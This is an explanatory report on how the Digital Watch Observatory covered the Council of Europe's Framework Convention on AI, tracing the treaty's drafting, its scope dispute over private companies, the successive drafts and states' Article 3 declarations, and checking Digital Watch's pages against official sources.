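# Digital Watch coverage of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

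## The treaty and the site that tracked it

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty from the Council of Europe. Its full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", and states that join it undertake to keep the development and use of AI consistent with those three principles. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's member states, adopted it on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it on its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI.

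Government delegates negotiated the convention in the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) between 2022 and March 2024. Their drafting sessions were confidential, so most outsiders had to rely on the drafts that CAI released and on reports about them. The Digital Watch Observatory, a digital policy website run from Geneva, collected both.

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. People often mistake it for the European Union, partly because the two organisations' bodies have similar names. The European Council, for instance, belongs to the EU. The Council of Europe publishes a short glossary to distinguish them. Its court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, while the Court of Justice in Luxembourg rules on EU law. National parliaments appoint the 306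 members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, while EU citizens elect the European Parliament directly. All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, as do Switzerland, Norway, Turkey and the United Kingdom.

What matters more is how far each organisation can bind a government. EU members have handed decisions in certain fields to common institutions and must follow the law that those institutions make. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, most of which its members are free to join or ignore, and an older explainer by the Council of Europe concedes that it tends to rely on political peer pressure, with few sanctions. (The explainer counts 47 members because Russia had not yet left. The contrast still holds.)

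For AI, the result is two different kinds of law. The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that supply or deploy AI systems. The Convention binds only the states that join it, and Article 3 lets each state choose how to deal with companies. Where both apply, Article 27 of the Convention has EU members use EU rules among themselves, as long as this doesn't undermine the Convention's purpose or its application to other parties. In his introduction to a reprint of the treaty, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Rotenberg (2025) compares the two legal orders to a binary star, each pulling on the other. Marc Rotenberg heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy network, and took part in the drafting, so his introduction is a sympathetic participant's account.

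### Framework conventions, signature and ratification

The word "framework" in the title refers to the treaty's level of detail. The treaty is still binding on those who have joined it. The Council of Europe's Treaty Office counts framework conventions, like conventions and charters, as treaties under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work.

Lawyers have no fixed definition of a framework convention. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, describes the usual pattern, which comes mainly from environmental law. States first agree on objectives, broad commitments and a system of governance, and leave detailed rules and specific targets to other agreements, often protocols. The Convention fits this pattern, since its preamble refers to future instruments on specific issues. The experts who examined the idea for the Council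 of Europe in 2020 thought that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser treaty more readily, and that rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Matz-Lück, however, warns that framework conventions are not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than other treaties.

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone, and even specialists confuse them. Rotenberg writes in the introduction that the Convention was adopted in September 2024, but that was the month it opened for signature.

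The Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty by two thirds of the votes cast, provided that these also make up a majority of all its members. The text is then final, except for corrections of minor errors. The official bilingual text from the Council of Europe (2024), for example, carries a note that the ministers' deputies approved corrections to the French in April 2025. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty.

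A state that signs the treaty declares that it intends to become a party. The treaty does not yet bind the state, but under the Vienna Convention the state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it will not join. A state gives its definitive consent to be bound by ratifying the treaty, a step some states call "acceptance" or "approval". The Council of Europe sets no deadline between signing and ratifying, so a government can get publicity for signing and then delay ratification for years or never ratify.

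Ratification has no effect until the treaty enters into force. Article 30 requires five signatories to consent to be bound, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The Convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 March, the three months would end on 10 June and the Convention would apply from 1 July. The EU can sign and ratify in its own right, but it is not a Council of Europe member state, so it counts towards the five but not the three.

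Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, may also sign because they took part in the talks. Any other country has to wait until the Convention is in force and then needs an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

### What the parties undertake

The Convention covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems", from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to retirement. The drafters took their broad definition of an AI system from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

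The main aid to understanding the treaty's articles is the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary that went to the ministers with the treaty. It is not an authoritative interpretation, but it records what the drafters intended. They wanted states' existing human rights obligations to apply when an AI system makes or shapes a decision, and did not intend to create new human rights.

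The treaty also gives governments a lot of freedom in how they comply. Under Article 1, a party must "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters included "maintain" so that a state could rely on laws it already has. A measure can be a statute, administrative guidance, a circular or a line of court decisions. It should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

Seven principles make up the core of the text.

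| Article | Principle | What each party undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Measures to respect both |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Adequate requirements suited to the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Measures to ensure that those responsible answer for adverse impacts |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Measures aimed at equality, including gender equality, and at overcoming existing inequalities |
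| 11 | Privacy and personal data protection | Protection of privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards for individuals |
| 12 | Reliability | Measures, "as appropriate", to promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs |
| 13 | Safe innovation | An invitation to enable supervised environments for testing |

The wording gets softer towards the end of the table. Articles 8, 9 and 11 require a party to "ensure" something, Article 12 requires it only to promote something, and Article 13 only calls on it to act. Even the firm articles are general, because the drafters wanted them to fit circumstances that change quickly. Article 7 alone would probably not give a judge enough to decide a case.

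The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose a public office uses an AI system to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, and turns an applicant down. Article 14 requires the state to have rules for documenting relevant information about the system, giving it to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, passing it on to the applicant. The information must be sufficient for the applicant to contest the decision, and the applicant must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. The Council of Europe gives the example of human review, before or after the decision takes effect. Where appropriate, people should also be told that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website.

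The duty to document, however, covers only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights. The duty to give people enough information to contest a decision applies only if the system made the decision or "substantially informed" it. Each party judges for itself when a system meets these thresholds, within the limits of its existing human rights obligations, so a reluctant government could set them high.

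Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Risk and impact assessments must consider the system's context and intended use, and the severity and probability of harm. Where appropriate, they should also consider the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Assessment continues throughout the system's life, with monitoring and documentation, and where appropriate includes tests before first use and after any significant change. A state can do part of this itself by sorting systems into risk classes in its regulations, or it can assign the work to the organisations that build and run them.

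The same article requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Unlike the AI Act, the Convention does not list forbidden practices, so a government that finds no use incompatible does not have to ban any. Rotenberg is therefore being generous when he reads the Convention as recognising that certain AI systems have to be prohibited.

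Supervision is light as well. Each party must set up or designate an independent oversight mechanism at home, and must report on what it has done to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The conference can make non-binding recommendations. The Convention creates no court, and states that disagree about its meaning are to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

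### What falls outside

Article 3 also limits the Convention's reach in matters of national security, defence and research.

A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The Convention still covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers a dual-use system to the extent that the system is intended for purposes other than security.

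The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's scope.

The treaty exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters expected a system to comply in principle once its developer made it available, including in how the developer had designed and built it.

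The security exemption seems the easiest of these limits to stretch, because the text refers to each party's own interests and appoints no outside body to decide what those interests cover. Member states still answer to the European Court of Human Rights, but under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

### Digital Watch

The Digital Watch observatory belongs to the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss initiative for debate and training on digital policy. According to the platform, the Swiss foreign ministry and the Federal Office of Communications started it in 2014 to strengthen Geneva's role as a digital hub. DiploFoundation (Diplo) operates the platform. The observatory launched in September 2015, according to a notice on the Internet Society's website (Internet Society, 2015).

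Digital Watch is funded largely by Swiss public money. Its website footer names the Swiss Confederation and the Republic and Canton of Geneva as supporters, without giving sums. Switzerland is a member of the Council of Europe and therefore had a vote in CAI, so one of the governments that negotiated the Convention helps fund this account of the negotiation. Digital Watch describes itself as a "neutral one-stop shop", and Swiss funding is not evidence against that. The funding hardly matters for dates and drafts, which anyone can compare with the originals in Strasbourg, but it could matter more for what Digital Watch chooses to report.

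According to its About page, more than 30 digital policy experts around the world produce Digital Watch's research and analysis, supported by creative and technical teams at Diplo. They keep a running summary of developments, overviews of policy processes and a calendar, and they offer "just-in-time reporting" from events. They sort this material into more than 50 issues under seven headings, using a scheme that Jovan Kurbalija first developed in 1997. The page also mentions data mining of open data. Automation was already part of the pitch at the launch, when the Swiss ambassador Alexandre Fasel promised a mix of traditional analysis and research based on "cognitive science and big data".

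However, the About page has no statement about AI, so readers cannot tell from it whether the staff use AI to summarise articles or transcribe speech, or who checks the results if they do. This gap is small for an overview that links to official documents, but larger for a short news summary or a long transcript, where a wrong name or number is easy to miss.

Digital Watch covered the Convention in four forms, which differ in what they can prove:

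- The process page, Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, is a record of documents, with CAI's mandate, its membership, the successive drafts and the lists of decisions from its ten meetings.
- The stored drafts are copies of a primary text, and they are good evidence of what CAI had on the table at a given date.
- The news items are second-hand summaries, often of another outlet's report, and can repeat its mistakes.
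- The session reports pair a summary with a transcript of a conference session, which is evidence of what a speaker said about the Convention and no proof that the speaker was right.

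## The process page and the published drafts

Digital Watch's process page covers the Convention from the first preparatory committee in 2019 to adoption in May 2024. Its list of meetings and account of the drafts largely agree with the Council of Europe's own papers, but the page doesn't cover the closed group of governments that wrote the text. By 2026 it was badly out of date.

### From preparation to adoption

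The Council of Europe set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to find out whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Digital Watch's short entry on CAHAI ends with the committee's December 2021 paper on the possible elements of such a framework. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives a fuller history, based partly on interviews. In its feasibility study of December 2020, CAHAI favoured a new binding treaty over a non-binding text or a revision of older treaties. Respondents to a consultation in spring 2021 broadly supported the idea but disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly.

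CAI took over in January 2022. Under the terms of reference on the process page, it was to negotiate a legal framework that "can be composed of" a binding instrument, which allowed a treaty without requiring one. According to Hoxtell, the ministers gave CAI a mandate in June 2022 to negotiate a binding agreement. The page has no entry for that decision.

The ten meetings on the page, from April 2022 to March 2024, match the official list on the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page. The list doesn't show how slowly the talks began. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the EU delegation could only ask questions at the September 2022 meeting because it did not yet have authority to negotiate. Hoxtell's interviewees told him that European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received their mandate that November,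 since the EU was still working on its own AI Act. He dates the start of serious negotiation to spring 2023.

CAI was supposed to finish by September 2023. That April, according to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting* (2023), delegates doubted that they could. In June, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the September meeting had been cancelled and that CAI would probably not approve a text until March or April 2024. The cancellation explains why the process page lists no meetings between June and October.

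CAI approved the text at its tenth meeting, held from 11 to 14 March 2024. The Ministers' Deputies, who act for the foreign ministers between sessions, approved it on 30 April, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

### Who could vote and who could attend

Each Council of Europe member state had one vote in CAI. Digital Watch divides everyone else into "participants" and "observers", neither of which could vote. The participants included other Council of Europe bodies, the EU, international organisations such as the OECD, and five states: Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States. The observers included Israel, technology companies and about twenty advocacy groups, professional associations and research bodies.

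Votes were a poor guide to influence. Hoxtell found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, and neither had one.

Digital Watch copied its list from CAI's original terms of reference and did not add the states and organisations that joined later. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay became observer states in October 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023), and Australia followed in December, according to the Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024). The page therefore lists only six of the eleven non-member states that may sign the Convention. It also omits at least thirteen organisations that CAI later admitted, among them the European Trade Union Confederation.

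### The four drafts

CAI went through the text in three rounds, called readings. It published a draft before each reading and a final text after the last.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January, was a proposal by the chair and secretariat of CAI, which released it in February. The consolidated working draft of July 2023 followed the first reading. It contained both provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed on and new proposals by the chair, with an asterisk marking the proposals that the committee had not yet discussed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, contained the results of the second reading, with square brackets around wording still in dispute. The fourth draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), went to the Ministers'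 Deputies in March. They approved a slightly later version, so anyone quoting the treaty should use the adopted text.

Digital Watch has a paragraph on each draft that correctly describes its status. It also reproduced the full July text on a separate page, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023). The copy keeps the asterisks and the warning that the text was not final. Readers need the official version, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft* (2023), for the exact date, 7 July, and the document number.

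The drafts on the process page begin with the "revised" zero draft of January 2023 and omit the text it revised, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022). That restricted paper is dated 30 June 2022, and the civil liberties group Statewatch later put it online with governments' comments in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, the chair suggested definitions of practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. Readers who start with the revised draft won't see these definitions, because it dropped them and only asked states to provide for the possibility of a ban.

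### One provision compared: human review

The drafts are most useful when read side by side. For example, the procedural safeguards for automated decisions and for contact with chatbots are in Article 20 of the revised zero draft, Article 14 of the July draft and Article 15 of the two later drafts.

| Draft | Decisions that affect human rights | Contact with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | "a right to human review of the decisions" | A right to know that it is not a human and, where appropriate, the option of a human instead |
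| July 2023 | "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", with no mention of human review | The same right, unless the fact is obvious, and the same option |
| December 2023 | The same guarantees, after an opening clause recognising "the importance of human review / [oversight]" | Notice that it is not a human, with several qualifications still in brackets; no option of a human |
| March 2024 | Guarantees where a system "significantly impacts upon" human rights, with no mention of human review | States "seek to ensure" notice, "as appropriate for the context" |

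The right to human review appeared in the published drafts for six months. It returned in December as an acknowledgement that imposed no duty, but was then dropped from the article and remains only as an example in the Explanatory Report. The threshold for the safeguard also rose, from any decision affecting human rights that AI made or "substantially informed" in the January 2023 draft to a significant impact in the final article.

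The loss is smaller than it may seem, because even the January version left the right to each state's domestic law, and the next article let states restrict it where necessary and proportionate.

The July change to Article 14 also needs careful reading, because the asterisk there marks wording that the committee had not discussed. The chair had removed human review after delegations asked in April for changes to the safeguards. The December version is better evidence of the governments' positions, since Council of Europe drafters left "oversight" in brackets as a possible alternative to "review".

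The drafts do not show which government wanted the weaker wording, and the meeting reports mostly list proposals without naming the delegations that made them.

### The drafting group

At the September 2022 meeting, CAI created a separate group to draft the treaty. Only potential parties, meaning states and the EU, could belong to it, and it reported to the full committee, known as the plenary. Civil society groups and companies could attend the plenary but not the drafting sessions.

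The process page doesn't mention this group, though it links to the list of decisions from that meeting, in which the Council of Europe recorded the group's creation. A reader who stopped at the page's long list of observers could reasonably assume that the observers were present while governments settled the wording.

Six organisations objected in a letter to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider. They were AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis, Fair Trials, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations within the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records the argument that followed in January 2023. The organisations complained of "having been excluded" and asked to join the group or at least observe its work. Four member states supported closer observation.

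Schneider replied that the committee had already made its decision, and he invited the voting members to consider whether to change it. In his view, openness did not mean that everyone could join every discussion. CAHAI had involved civil society extensively, and its work had shaped the draft. He also proposed that the plenary meet before and after each drafting session, where everyone present could suggest wording. Within days of a session, they would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could comment again until the next plenary.

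The committee noted the concerns, endorsed the routine and kept the group closed.

Accounts of who wanted the drafting closed agree well enough to make American pressure likely. The official report of the September meeting attributes the idea of a smaller group to "some Delegations". Euractiv reported that the United States had requested and obtained closed drafting, and Statewatch also named the United States. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by Rotenberg and two co-authors, blamed "non-Member States", though Rotenberg's organisation had signed the letter and was not neutral.

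Officials also told Hoxtell that a group of states alone could work faster and speak more frankly, and that delegations' positions had been leaking. The leaks do not fit the timing well as a reason for creating the group, because the reports of the September and January meetings do not mention them. The Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting* (2023) records that in February 2023 Schneider condemned "recent breaches" and the secretariat raised the classification of papers from restricted to confidential. Leaks may still have helped to keep the group closed.

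Schneider's routine worked less well for outsiders than it sounded. Hoxtell found that outsiders had little time to comment on drafts, and that confidentiality made it hard for organisations to consult their own members. According to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, civil society groups wrote to the chair again in July 2023 to regret their exclusion. Officials then changed the order of the December meeting so that the drafting group met first and the plenary could discuss its results. The Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023) shows that the plenary received the new text the day before its session.

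The drafting group also held informal meetings between plenaries, five of them by January 2024. The process page lists none of these, so its count of ten meetings covers only plenaries.

The complaint continued until CAI approved the treaty in March 2024, when the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions issued a statement objecting to the treaty's contents and to how the committee had examined it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy joined the statement, according to the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024). Although civil society was excluded from the drafting, officials told Hoxtell that its arguments had changed some wording, especially in the Explanatory Report. He also credits civil society with the duty to assess AI's impact in Article 16, although the chair's draft of January 2023 already provided for such assessments.

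The chair who defended the closed group came from Switzerland, which also helps fund Digital Watch. That makes the omission worth noticing, but it is weak evidence of bias because the page describes no arguments inside CAI, and one of its links leads to the decision.

### Dates and currency

Digital Watch dates the Parliamentary Assembly's opinion on the draft to 16 April 2024. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* gives the date as 18 April, which is probably right, along with the opinion's number (303) and the vote (66 to 0).

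Other Digital Watch pages contain similar errors. *Council of Europe's Committee on AI advances its work on international instrument* gives the 22nd as the last day of the September 2022 meeting, which is one day too early. *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* also gives an end date one day too early for the January 2024 meeting, though it was an advance notice and the schedule may have changed. None of these errors affects the order of events.

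The age of the process page is a bigger problem. A copy stored on 24 May 2026 still describes the September 2024 signing in Vilnius and the choice of a new CAI chair that month as future events. This suggests that Digital Watch last revised the text in the summer of 2024, after the ministers adopted the treaty. It may have updated the page since May 2026.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) met four more times after March 2024, ending with its fourteenth plenary on 3 to 5 November 2025, but the stored copy lists none of these meetings. Digital Watch's *10th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* called the March 2024 meeting the last, which was true only of the negotiation. CAI spent much of the later period on HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, which the process page mentions as future work without naming it. Mario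 Hernández Ramos of Spain became chair, and Schneider became vice-chair.

CAI no longer exists. According to the Council of Europe, CAI's mandate ran from 2022 to 2025, and the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) has succeeded it. CDNET began work on 1 January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*. It has taken over HUDERIA and promotes signatures and ratifications of the Convention until the treaty is in force and the parties have their own conference.

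## News items and the dispute over private companies

Digital Watch's news items are most useful on the dispute over whether the treaty's duties should extend to the AI activities of private companies, which nearly stopped the treaty. The main item is *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*. Its account of the disagreement is broadly right, but several details are wrong or overstated.

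The item has no date. It describes a plenary that ended on 26 January 2024, and a copy on another website, Hi-Network's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* (2024), is dated 2 February, so Digital Watch probably published the item between those dates. A law firm's summary of the same events, Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), doesn't help date the item because it is dated 10 January, two weeks before the meeting it describes.

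### Opt-in and opt-out

According to Digital Watch, the United States and other observer states wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, with an "opt-in" for any state that wished to include companies. The European Commission offered an "opt-out" instead. The plenary did not settle the matter.

The two models differ in what happens if a government does nothing. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. Under the opt-in, the state would have no duties under the Convention concerning the bank unless it had accepted them, while under the opt-out it would have those duties unless it had declared an exemption. A government could keep its companies exempt under either model, but under the opt-out it would have to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the American proposal would spare governments this embarrassment.

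The American negotiators also had a legal difficulty. Officials told Hoxtell that Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and that the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators could accept binding rules for governments' use of AI, and for companies working on a government's behalf, but did not want a treaty to go further than domestic policy on everyone else. They insisted that the United States could sign only with an opt-in.

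Part of the American technology industry wanted the same result for other reasons. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter from three trade groups to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken. The title reverses the groups' position. They opposed binding duties for the private sector and warned that giving regulatory authority to an unelected European body could undermine American leadership in AI. The companies that attended CAI seem to have been less worried. Hoxtell found that they said little and that their attendance fell considerably after July 2023. American firms expected no new rules from the treaty, and European firms would have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

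Another Digital Watch item, *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, gives more of the Commission's reasoning. It is also undated, but probably earlier, since it describes the Commission as preparing to oppose the American plan. The Commission argued that an automatic exemption for companies would erode human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law. It also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act. Under the Commission's opt-out, states could have exempted private entities only from certain obligations and for a limited time, according to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*.

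The EU was less united than either item suggests. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* names Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland and Hungary as supporters of a limited scope, which they thought more countries would accept. Hoxtell adds Romania to the list and reports that the Commission also put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. EU governments lost little by this, since a weaker treaty would not weaken the AI Act.

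American participation mattered to the organisers because the leading AI companies are based in the United States. Without it, the treaty would have had little claim to set a global standard, and Akin reported that the United States and its allies had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. The organisers may also have had a financial motive. An anonymous source told Euractiv in 2023 that the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for promoting the treaty, as it did for the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. A single unnamed source is weak evidence of why CAI's secretariat tolerated the opt-in.

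Civil society groups had a good answer to the American legal argument. In a letter to Blinken, quoted in the Council of Europe's parliamentary report on the draft, they pointed out that the United States could take an exception for itself wherever the treaty conflicted with American law, without asking every other country to give up safeguards. The opt-out would have allowed this, but the exemption would have attracted attention.

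### The deadlock item as evidence

Digital Watch credits its item on the deadlock to Euractiv, so the two count as one source. The Council of Europe's record of the January plenary confirms that the scope was still undecided, including how to treat public and private actors, but does not mention a stalemate or attribute positions to governments. Hoxtell's interviews are better evidence of the opt-in and opt-out positions because he spoke to people involved in the talks, although he also cites press reports.

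The item's clearest mistake is to call the Council of Europe's 46 members "member states of the EU". A reader who believed this would conclude that the Commission spoke for all 46, but 19 of them were outside the EU and free to disagree. One of these, the United Kingdom, backed the United States. Digital Watch, however, presents the dispute as one between the Council of Europe and observer countries. CADE and Akin make a related mistake by listing the United Kingdom as an observer, although it was a full member. The item also refers to an opt-out for "private countries", where it must mean companies.

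Digital Watch also claimed that the negotiators had removed several protections and added broad exemptions. Readers can check these claims against the draft published in December (Council of Europe, 2023) and the adopted text (Council of Europe, 2024).

| Claim in the item | Draft of December 2023 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of health and the environment removed | Article 11 protects health, with "and the environment" in brackets | No such article; the preamble mentions both |
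| Promotion of trust removed | Article 12 is called "Reliability and trust" | Article 12 is called "Reliability" but still promotes trust in AI outputs |
| Human oversight requirements removed | Article 7 requires oversight; Article 15 recognises human review or oversight | Article 8 requires oversight; Article 15 mentions neither |
| Research excluded | Two of three options exempt it unless testing or use could interfere with rights | Exempt before a system is available for use, with a similar exception for testing |
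| National security and defence exempted | Four versions of a security clause; defence excluded | Security exempted on certain understandings; defence excluded |
| Law enforcement exempted | No exemption in Article 3 | No exemption in Article 3 |

The claim about health and the environment is wrong for the December draft but right for the final treaty. The drafting group amended the text during the January meeting, so Euractiv may have seen a version from between the two. The Council of Europe's record shows that the plenary was still discussing whether to give health and the environment more prominence. It was also considering moving the word "trust" from the title of Article 12 to the preamble, which would explain the second claim. Digital Watch refers only to "the current draft", so readers can't tell which version it meant.

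The claim about law enforcement has the least support. The closest wording is in the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft, which allowed restrictions on the treaty's principles for purposes that included investigating crime, where national law and international obligations already permitted such restrictions. That passage had been removed by December, and the final treaty generally covers ordinary policing.

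Digital Watch also called the security exemptions "much broader" than those in the AI Act. That claim is hard to defend, since the AI Act also excludes military, defence and national security purposes. The Convention uses looser wording, exempting activities "related to" the protection of national security interests, but it attaches a human rights condition to the exemption.

The item's claim that these exemptions came from the Commission's wish to match the AI Act is better supported. Hoxtell found that EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to include national security. The United States wanted it included, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join the treaty and exempt their security services, but it eventually conceded. The EU therefore pushed for the narrower treaty on national security, although the United States had done so on companies.

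### From the drafts to Article 3

The chair's first public draft, which the Council of Europe released in early 2023, covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Its chapter on essential services such as health, housing and finance addressed both kinds of actor together and would have covered the bank's loan system.

In July 2023 the chair proposed a simpler scope clause for the Council of Europe's draft. The clause applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It no longer mentioned public or private actors, but it still covered companies because it didn't distinguish between the two groups. The committee had not yet discussed the new wording.

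By December there were three options. The Council of Europe set them out side by side:

- Option A kept the July approach and made no distinction between public and private actors.
- Option B applied the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private entities, each state would take "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C kept a general scope but put the distinction in a later chapter, where states would only have to address private-sector risks "progressively".

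These options include neither the opt-in nor the opt-out. According to the Council of Europe's parliamentary report, opt-out clauses first appeared in the version sent out before the final plenary in March 2024. One of them set strict conditions and still required a state that opted out to address the risks from its companies. The drafting group replaced these clauses with the present compromise at the end of the talks. CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty* describes a late-evening plenary and negotiations mainly between the Commission and the American delegation.

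Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's adopted text has two parts. Under paragraph 1(a), each party must apply the Convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. If a tax office hires a company to run a system that selects people for audit, the Convention covers the company's work on that system in the same way as the office's own.

The bank comes under paragraph 1(b), which requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of other private actors in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain the Convention's principles and its rules on remedies, risk assessment and implementation. A state that applied them would need to ensure,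 for example, that a customer had an effective remedy if the bank's system violated their rights.

The treaty does not define those measures. In *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had observer status in CAI, thought they could include non-binding codes or self-regulation. The draft commentary quoted in the Council of Europe's parliamentary report is a little stricter. It requires a state to do more than acknowledge the risks and to have "legislative, administrative or other measures" to deal with them. The words "or other" still leave room for a voluntary code, if the state can show that it serves the treaty's purpose.

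A party also cannot use the choice to reduce its existing international human rights obligations, and its reports to the Conference of the Parties must cover both paragraphs. A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but Article 3 does not prevent a state from moving the other way.

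Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed. In practice this is mostly right, because the full obligations reach companies only where a state chooses to apply them. But the result is stronger than a pure opt-in, because a state that declines must still address private-sector risks and put its choice on record. Hoxtell credits the latter requirement to the Commission.

### Three declarations

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to June 2026, contains Article 3 declarations from Norway, Ukraine and the EU.

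Norway made the simplest declaration when it signed the convention on 5 September 2024, saying it "shall apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors. The declaration has no qualifications and does not name the Norwegian laws that will give effect to it.

Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" without saying what they would be. The rest of its declaration on this point largely repeats the treaty's language about conforming with its object and purpose. The declaration meets the requirement to choose a method, but a Ukrainian bank or its customers would learn almost nothing from it.

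When the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, though it added that other EU law may contribute. This is formally the same choice as Norway's, but it ties the treaty's broad principles to one detailed regulation. If the EU later weakened the AI Act, its duties under the Convention would stay the same, and it might need other laws to meet them.

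The compromise leaves much to each government, and their declarations differ. Norway and the EU accepted all the obligations that the United States had resisted, while Ukraine used the flexibility that American negotiators had won. The United States has signed without making a declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

### Criticism and the case for the compromise

In its April 2024 opinion, published by the Council of Europe, the Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. It argued that because many AI systems come from private companies, treating these companies differently "creates a significant loophole". It also argued that letting each state choose how to cover private actors made the obligations less predictable.

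The Assembly also thought that the compromise went against the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which already requires states to protect people from certain abuses by private actors. However, Council of Europe members still have those duties whatever they declare under Article 3, so the loophole is potentially wider for states outside the court's jurisdiction, such as the United States.

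The Assembly did not propose amending the clause on companies. Its rapporteur, the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, had preferred Option A and would have accepted an opt-out, but she considered reopening the negotiations unrealistic. Her report treated the duty to report as compensation for the weaker scope. The Assembly asked all member states to apply the full obligations to private actors and hoped that peer pressure would persuade any that held back. Norway has done so, but Ukraine has not.

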